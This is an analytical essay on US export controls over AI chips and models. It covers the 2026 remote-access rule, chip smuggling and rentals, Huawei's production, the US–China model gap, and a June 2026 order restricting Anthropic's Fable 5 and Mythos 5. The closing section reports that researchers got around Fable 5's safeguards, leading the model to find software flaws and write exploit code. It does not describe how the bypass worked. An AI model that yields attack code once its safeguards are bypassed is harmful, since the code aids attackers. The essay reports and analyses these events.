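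The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the rental of computing power by regulating the chips rather than the rental itself. Under this interim rule, which took effect on 19 November, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. In export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability, so sellers cannot avoid the requirement by not asking how the chips will be used. Officials review applications case by case.

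Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains several details that make the rule harder to avoid:

- The threshold is 12 million TPP at one data centre, or across several that share work through a network as if they were one.
- The rule covers later changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and then takes on a large Chinese one, it needs a licence, even if the current owner of the chips had no part in the original sale.
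- Foreign-made equipment usually escapes US export law if American parts make up only a small share of its value. That exception does not apply here, so putting a restricted chip in a foreign server doesn't help.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so up to 757 of them stay under the threshold. The Malaysian data centre with 1,000 H100s could therefore rent about three-quarters of them to Chinese companies without this licence. With B200s, the limit is about 333 chips.

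At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, which is fairly typical in training, 757 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take more than ten years, so the rule prevents frontier training on a single cluster of this size. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. A run like that would take about five months on 757 H100s.

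The threshold will also weaken over time, as FLOP thresholds do. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, a cluster like this that would need ten years to train a model today could train an equally capable one in one year by the end of 2027.

A company could also rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected data centres. Training one large model this way would be slow, because the sites would need to exchange data constantly. It would work much better for serving customers or running many small experiments, which are easy to split between sites.

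Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking public comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster thinks some claims in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals can be contested, which matters to operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat. This spares Chinese shopping and video companies much disruption. But the same chips can train a language model, so somebody has to check what the customer runs on them, and a data centre operator that earns money from the customer has little reason to look closely.

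The rule also seems to leave out data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them are not exported. House members Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to deal with Chinese use of American cloud services. The bill would be much weaker than a licence requirement. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes it as letting cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily.

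The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing this one. BIS will still have to enforce it, and much of the evidence it needs is in foreign companies' customer records. To get other governments' help, the Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

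### Machines that make chips

Controls on finished chips would achieve little if China could make enough good chips itself. So the October 2022 rules also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips, and required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip factories in China. This included servicing machines that a factory already owned.

American companies make many of the tools for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip, but not the leading lithography machines. The United States therefore needed the cooperation of the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Japan, which makes lithography machines and many other tools. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. In 2023, Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls, and the Netherlands began to require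 export licences for the better machines of ASML's previous generation. A factory can still use those older machines to print quite fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended American controls to more foreign-made chipmaking tools, using the same legal method that brings Taiwanese chips under US law. It exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with suitable controls of their own, which gave allies a reason to adopt such controls before the US applied its own. The rule also restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory, without which even a fast processor makes a mediocre AI chip.

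Allies' controls have generally been looser on spare parts and servicing. These machines need constant maintenance, so a ban on servicing would affect factories that already have all the equipment they need. It would also cost ASML and Japanese toolmakers revenue from one of their largest markets, and their governments have been reluctant to impose that loss at the US government's request.

A Chinese company can also get around the controls by having a foreign factory make chips it has designed. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories to presume that any advanced processor they make is a restricted AI chip. A factory can overcome the presumption in several ways, for instance if an approved company designed the chip. The November 2026 rule removed some of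 those ways for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

### Checking where a chip is

After a sale, an exporter usually knows only where it sent the chips. Officials can visit a data centre, but a few inspectors can't count hundreds of thousands of chips across dozens of countries. Location verification would use the chips to provide some evidence of where they are.

The simplest method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to make the trip both ways, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

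*d* = 100*t*

where *d* is in kilometres and *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds.

Suppose a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds. The chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away if the signal travels by fibre, or 1,500 if it travels by radio at the full speed of light. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be far away or the network might be congested. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but would need help from something near the server to make it seem closer.

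The main weakness of location verification is that it depends on the chip to respond using a secret key. If someone extracted the key, a small computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. Regulators would then have to treat the missing response as suspicious and send an inspector, which would be far easier than inspecting every chip.

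As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require location verification on advanced chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Nvidia has opposed building "kill switches" or back doors into its chips, arguing that hackers would exploit them. This is a strong objection to a remote off switch, but a weaker one to verifying location through a signed reply from the chip, which gives nobody control of it. Nvidia has itself developed optional software that lets data centre operators track where their chips are.

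Location verification could also reduce chip sales. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, including location tracking, and some lawful buyers in other countries may not want an American agency to know where their hardware is. Nor does location verification stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A chip in Malaysia would pass every test even if a company in Beijing used it all day.

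### The defence bill

Congress may soon write parts of these controls into law. The annual defence bill contains the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. Lawmakers had begun trying to add the three measures by July, when Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

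The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The ban would change little at first because those chips already exceed the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review. Its main effect would be to require an act of Congress to loosen the policy, which the president can now do through a new BIS rule, as happened with the H200 in January. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment and aims to align allies' controls with American ones.

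House and Senate negotiators have agreed on a single text of these provisions, released late on 8 December. It was due before the House Rules Committee the next day, after which it needs a final vote in each chamber, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). A year earlier, the Senate's defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The House's bill did not include the act, and negotiators left it out of the final text.

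### What the controls leave alone

The United States can't recall chips that are already in China. Nvidia sold many of them legally, including A800s and H800s in 2022 and 2023, and smugglers brought in others. Their owners can keep using them for years, although the chips fall further behind newer ones and fail more often as they age. Chips in other countries are easier to regulate, since the November rule covers them as soon as they supply enough computing power to a Chinese company.

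Chips that Chinese companies design and make in China are also largely outside American control. The equipment and memory rules can make them scarcer and worse, but no exporter has to apply for a licence when Huawei sells a processor to a customer in Shanghai.

The controls do not stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model. US export law generally doesn't cover published information, and the Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, exempted open weights. A Chinese company can download an American open-weight model, adapt it on a modest number of chips and sell access to it. It would need many more chips to serve millions of customers, but a criminal group that wants the model only for itself could run it on hardware too weak or too common for the controls to matter.

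## What chip export controls have achieved

The American chip controls are meant to leave Chinese developers with fewer and worse chips than they would otherwise have. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. The present gap between the two countries doesn't measure the controls' effect, because American companies spend far more on data centres and would probably own more chips anyway.

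Other pressures make the effect of export controls even harder to isolate. Since 2025, the Chinese government has discouraged or blocked many purchases of American chips that the US government would have allowed, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distil. The most useful evidence is therefore about changes, such as how much more Chinese buyers had to pay for computing power and how they revised their plans when a rule changed.

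### China's share of computing power

Customs records show roughly where AI chips go. Using these records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by who bought them, and gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. That implies China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 2 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100). Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between the 5% and 9% figures.

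A falling share is consistent with the controls working, but also with American companies simply spending much more. Prices are better evidence. Before the April 2025 restrictions, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, the chip that Nvidia had slowed down to meet the rules. Together they had the arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s, so Chinese buyers paid about $82,000 for each H100-equivalent. In one smuggling case that Epoch AI lists, H100s were worth about $25,000 each.

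At that price, $18 billion would have bought 720,000 H100s, half a million more than the H20s were equal to. This somewhat overstates the loss, because the H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests, and Nvidia might not have had that many H100s to spare. But half a million is a quarter of everything China had by the end of 2025, so even a much smaller loss would matter.

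### Huawei's output

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips. Huawei's output would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of 23 million H100-equivalents. The highest share within Epoch AI's range is 6%.

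Epoch AI calculated the 1.5 million figure by adding up the memory Huawei could get, because memory limits the company's production. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
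| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that the company can't legally replace. The exact mix of chips is uncertain, though the total matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report. Many of the processors in its best 2025 chip reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan.

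Huawei's 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But if it costs around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it moves as much data in and out of memory per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which costs about twice as much. Huawei could therefore be fairly competitive at running trained models, although its less mature software uses the hardware less efficiently.

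Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. This is some of the strongest evidence that the controls constrain Huawei, because it is short of the memory and chipmaking machines that the United States and its allies restrict.

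China's own chips can still fill large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips, at a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and investigative journalism, which allege that nearly 300,000 were diverted. Epoch AI discounted this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, which gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by what each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

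The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end would mean that smugglers supplied about a fifth of China's computing power, and the high end more than half. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, for which Epoch AI had little evidence beyond the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, but this is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be, because both estimates draw on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security.

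Trade records provide more independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the difference as a sign of smuggling. $3 billion would buy about 100,000 chips at the prices in the largest American chip-smuggling indictment.

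The flow seems to have grown since. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, count at least $11 billion in 2026. Their main evidence is that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. The same trade category includes legal servers, so the average can't show how many AI chips each shipment held. They also estimate, from industry data they sell to subscribers, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is more power than a typical nuclear reactor produces.

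Drawing on Chinese government records, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) attributes part of the demand to universities. The price of smuggled chips is another sign of scarcity. Sellers in China can charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if a Huawei chip suited their purpose as well.

### Chips rented abroad

Smuggled and rented chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power before the November rule on remote access, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

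The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025, more than three times the number of H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered mainland China under American licences. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List, as Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts.

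The new rule on remote access had come into force four days earlier. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants began trying to sell their chips. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Rental prices move for many reasons, but a fall is what one would expect if a large group of customers had to leave the market.

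The same article gives the most direct evidence of how much a Chinese developer depends on rented chips. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter said it expects that gap to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas chips. A rival, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but may now release it in the first quarter of 2027 or later.

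If the time between Moonshot's releases doubled, the effect on its lag behind the frontier would depend on how much each release improved. If every new Kimi still came out as close to the frontier as before, the newest one would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add only three months to the lag. If each release brought only its usual improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its old pace and fall another six months behind each year. The actual effect would probably be somewhere in between. Moonshot also has other options, including data centres small enough to stay under the rule's threshold. Chinese financing filings indicate that it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes them.

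### The gap between the models

Evaluators usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models as the number of months since the best American models reached the best Chinese model's current score. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so comparisons of open and closed models measure much the same gap.

| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models and the frontier, by AISI | Start of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
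| Open-weight models and the frontier, by AISI | More recent | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, by CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, by Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports two figures from AISI, which suggest that the gap has shrunk by two or three months. CAISI estimates a longer gap than Epoch AI does, partly because the two use different tests. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model was the most capable Chinese one so far but trailed the leading American models.

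In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and for a few weeks the gap between American and Chinese models seemed almost gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's tests of front-end coding, which produces the parts of a website that visitors see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

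Kimi K3 did much worse at exploiting security flaws. CAISI tested this with a single set of 41 tasks, so the model's score is imprecise, but it trailed the American frontier by a wide margin. AISI's results for the model fit its earlier estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. A government worried about hackers should care more about these results than about those for website design. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the lag could grow to up to nine months. No evaluator has yet measured a lag that long in the models released since the new rule.

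These comparisons cover only released models, so they leave out the more powerful ones that American companies keep for internal use and any that Chinese companies are holding back. The same gap in capability also amounts to fewer months when progress is faster. If American models now improve twice as fast as they used to, a four-month lag today represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did before.

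### Why seven times the chips buys only months

A simple calculation shows how a large shortage of chips can produce a short lag. Let *k* be the number of times more training compute the leader has than the follower. Let *G* be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year, counting both larger training runs and better algorithms. If the follower's compute grows at the same rate and its algorithms are as good, its lag in years is

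*L* = ln *k* / ln *G*.

Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, and Ho's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year, so *G* is about 50. With *k* at 7, the lag is six months, which is close to what evaluators find.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, has modelled how the ratio between American and Chinese computing power might change under two policies. In the first, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the second, the government stops smuggling and unlicensed rentals and withdraws the H200 licences. The table also shows the lag the formula gives for each ratio.

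| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times (6 months) | 5 times (5 months) | 3 times (3 months) |
| Tighter controls | 12 times (8 months) | 17 times (9 months) | 5 times (5 months) |

Tighter controls would roughly double the ratio in 2027, but that would add only about two months to the lag, or between one and a half and three and a half months using Ho's full range for software progress. The formula also gives a rough estimate of the lag without any controls. If we guess that American companies would then have had three times China's computing power, the lag would have been about three months, and the controls would account for the other three months.

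The formula leaves out important factors. A developer with few chips can run fewer experiments, so its algorithms will probably be worse and its real lag longer. But a country can concentrate its chips on one training run, and scarcity encourages developers to use them efficiently. Z.AI says that a new design allows GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (weights), to match models with two to three trillion.

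### Distillation and the American response

Distillation shortens the lag further, because the follower doesn't have to discover everything for itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Kimi K3 results are consistent with that accusation but don't prove it. American companies' safeguards block many requests for attack code, so a model trained on their outputs should learn a good deal about websites and less about hacking.

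The main American response in 2026 has come from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their defences against distillation, and one of The Business Times' sources said these were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was late. Moonshot has since reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Such defences protect little unless every developer near the frontier adopts them, because distillers move to the developers that haven't.

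This also makes it harder to judge the chip controls. Z.AI missed its November date partly because distilling had become harder. The new chip rule took effect only on November 19, so it can't explain that delay, though it can explain the further delay Z.AI expects. If the lag grows over the next year, it will be very difficult to tell how much of the growth is due to chips.

### Serving customers

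A shortage of chips should also limit how many people a Chinese company can serve, but the evidence for this is thinner. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. However, revenue is a poor guide to usage because Chinese models are much cheaper. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) cites an estimate that they cost on average a sixth as much as American ones.

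The way the companies run their models is stronger evidence of a chip shortage. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes them processing users' requests in large batches. This lets each chip handle more requests but makes each user wait longer, so it is a sensible choice for a company that can't buy enough chips. Huawei designed its 950PR chip mainly for the stage in which a model reads the user's request, because that stage needs less of the fast memory that Huawei lacks.

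Chinese chips have only partly filled the gap. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware.

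The shortage probably limits Chinese companies' sales more than it limits the spread of their models. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, a company in Europe or the United States can run the model on chips that export controls don't stop it from buying. So the controls limit access outside China mainly by delaying publication. If Moonshot releases its next open-weight model six months late, everyone who wants to download it, including criminals, has to wait six months longer.

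### The H200 episode

In April 2025, the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, a slower Nvidia chip, which led Nvidia to take a $5.5 billion write-off. It allowed sales again in July, but the Chinese government then told Chinese companies not to buy the chip. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Brookings, the aim was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips that were good but not the best.

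Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 AI chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. By mid-May 2026 none of them had bought any, because Beijing wouldn't let them. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

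Beijing relented slightly in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). It gave no reason. Nvidia can't have counted most of the stored chips as sales in that quarter, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each.

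An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the stored chips' computing power equals almost a third of China's total at the end of 2025. For now, Beijing's import policy, not the American controls, is keeping the chips off the mainland.

People who oppose strict controls take the episode as proof that years of restrictions have taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. Brookings went furthest, saying in June that American companies had no share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their old position. The $2.4 billion quarter showed that this claim was too strong, although the halt in November made it look more plausible again.

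Supporters of controls can draw the opposite lesson. If Beijing turns away chips that Chinese companies badly want, selling them was never a realistic way to keep China dependent, and the chips that did get through would have added to China's computing power. The episode seems to support both points, because Chinese developers would buy as many H200s as they could get, while officials accept weaker models for a few years in exchange for a domestic chip industry.

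### Delay or self-sufficiency

Supporters of the export controls think the restrictions have delayed Chinese AI and made it more expensive. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Critics, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reply that the controls speed up China's progress towards self-sufficiency and cost American companies sales. Both sides could be right, since a policy can hold China back for five years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards.

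China wanted its own chips before the controls. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States cut it off from American technology and four years before the first broad restrictions. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates China's efforts to well before the AI boom. Brookings compares China's refusal of H200s to its exclusion of Visa and Mastercard from domestic payments for years while its own card network grew. That comparison somewhat weakens the case against the controls, because no American export control had provoked China to shut those companies out.

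The controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips. When Alibaba and Tencent could buy the best Nvidia chips, they had little reason to rewrite their software for a competitor's slower ones. After 2022 they had a reason to do so, and each company that switches gives Huawei money and experience. China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls, but they almost certainly strengthened it.

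The controls also slowed China's chipmaking by restricting the memory and machines that chip factories need. So far this effect looks larger than any boost they gave it. Huawei nearly doubled the number of chips it makes in a year but still produces under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Critics could be proved right later, since Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, and Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits vertically in Ascend chips from 2030 to make up for its older factories.

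Export controls have reduced sales, though the loss is easy to exaggerate. Nvidia lost money on H20s that it had made for China and then couldn't sell there. But while demand elsewhere exceeds supply, chips that don't go to China go to other customers, so Nvidia's main loss is its relationships with Chinese buyers rather than revenue. The lost revenue would grow if supply caught up with demand, or if Huawei began to compete for customers in other countries.

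Brookings also argues that Chinese companies no longer need American chips and that reported evasion looks marginal. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and Grunewald's combined figure for smuggled and rented chips both contradict this. Chinese companies would not pay smugglers up to twice the normal price for chips they didn't need.

### How near very powerful AI is

*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (Brookings, February 2026) argues that the value of the controls depends on how close AI is to far surpassing people. If that is a few years away and requires the best chips, a delay of even a year or two could decide which country gets there first. If progress has levelled off, models become a commodity and being a few months behind hardly matters, and the controls mainly give Chinese chipmakers a large market. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser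 who supports strict controls, agrees that much depends on this.

The reasoning is sound, but the article also said that scaling had hit a wall and progress had plateaued. Since then, an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and METR has found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Both results count against the claim of a plateau. By the article's own test, the case for the controls is stronger now than when the article came out.

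Chips would still matter even if AI capabilities plateaued. If the benefits of AI come from using it widely and not from having the best model, China needs enormous numbers of chips to run models for its factories, hospitals and offices. A shortage would then limit its everyday use of AI more than it would hurt its prestige.

Rhodium Group frames the current disagreement around AI systems that build their own successors. A few months could matter a great deal if such systems gave the first country to have them a decisive lead, but other countries would have time to catch up if the effects built up gradually over years. The controls are also likely to be most effective between now and about 2028, while China's shortage of memory chips is most severe. They would matter much less if very powerful AI arrived in the mid-2030s, when Chinese factories might be able to supply most of what Chinese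 developers need.

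## Export controls on access to models: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Chip controls take years to work, because they limit what foreign developers can build in the future. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied the same body of law to two American models already in use, and Anthropic cut off all its customers from both within hours.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a small group of trusted partners had Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real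 time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June the department allowed a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

During the eighteen-day shutdown, Anthropic's American staff could keep using both models for research, as they could under a hold on release. The order still affected work inside the company more than most evaluation mandates would, because it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who did not regain access to Mythos 5 until 26 June.

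### What counts as the export

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The June letter instead covered every foreign national in the world.

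The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The ban also covered users in Canada and Britain, which makes the second ground a strange basis for it.

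The letter also relied on the US deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident. The rule makes sense for an engineer who reads secret designs in a California office, but it is harder to apply to someone who types a question into Fable 5, because the weights stay on the company's servers and the user receives only an answer.

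The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that the government might treat as the export.

| The export | Who needs a licence to receive it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Strongest, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain them | Arguable, since the law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items |
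| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, since users never receive the technology |

A control on weights alone would not affect ordinary customers, but it would restrict some of the researchers best placed to fix a security problem. The June order also covered remote access, despite BIS's earlier opinions that remote access is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

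The Commerce Department's best reply is probably that selling a foreign company access to Fable 5 hands over part of the technology if the company can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. The deemed-export rule exempts programs in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from one to its source code. The comparison with reverse engineering is a good one, but distillation is a routine way to build models, so a judge might find it more like a transfer of technology.

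No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5, then dropped the case when it regained access.

Congress got only a partial explanation. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, who proposed the FRONTIER Act a month later, sent the department twelve questions. One question in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) was whether the department had followed the consultation process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. At a July hearing, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need other departments' approval, according to S&P Global (2026). Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether the interim control needed its own consultation.

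### The disputed bypass

The order followed a report from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that this was not new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. At least eight other models could write the same demonstration, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

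Officials described a much more serious bypass. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

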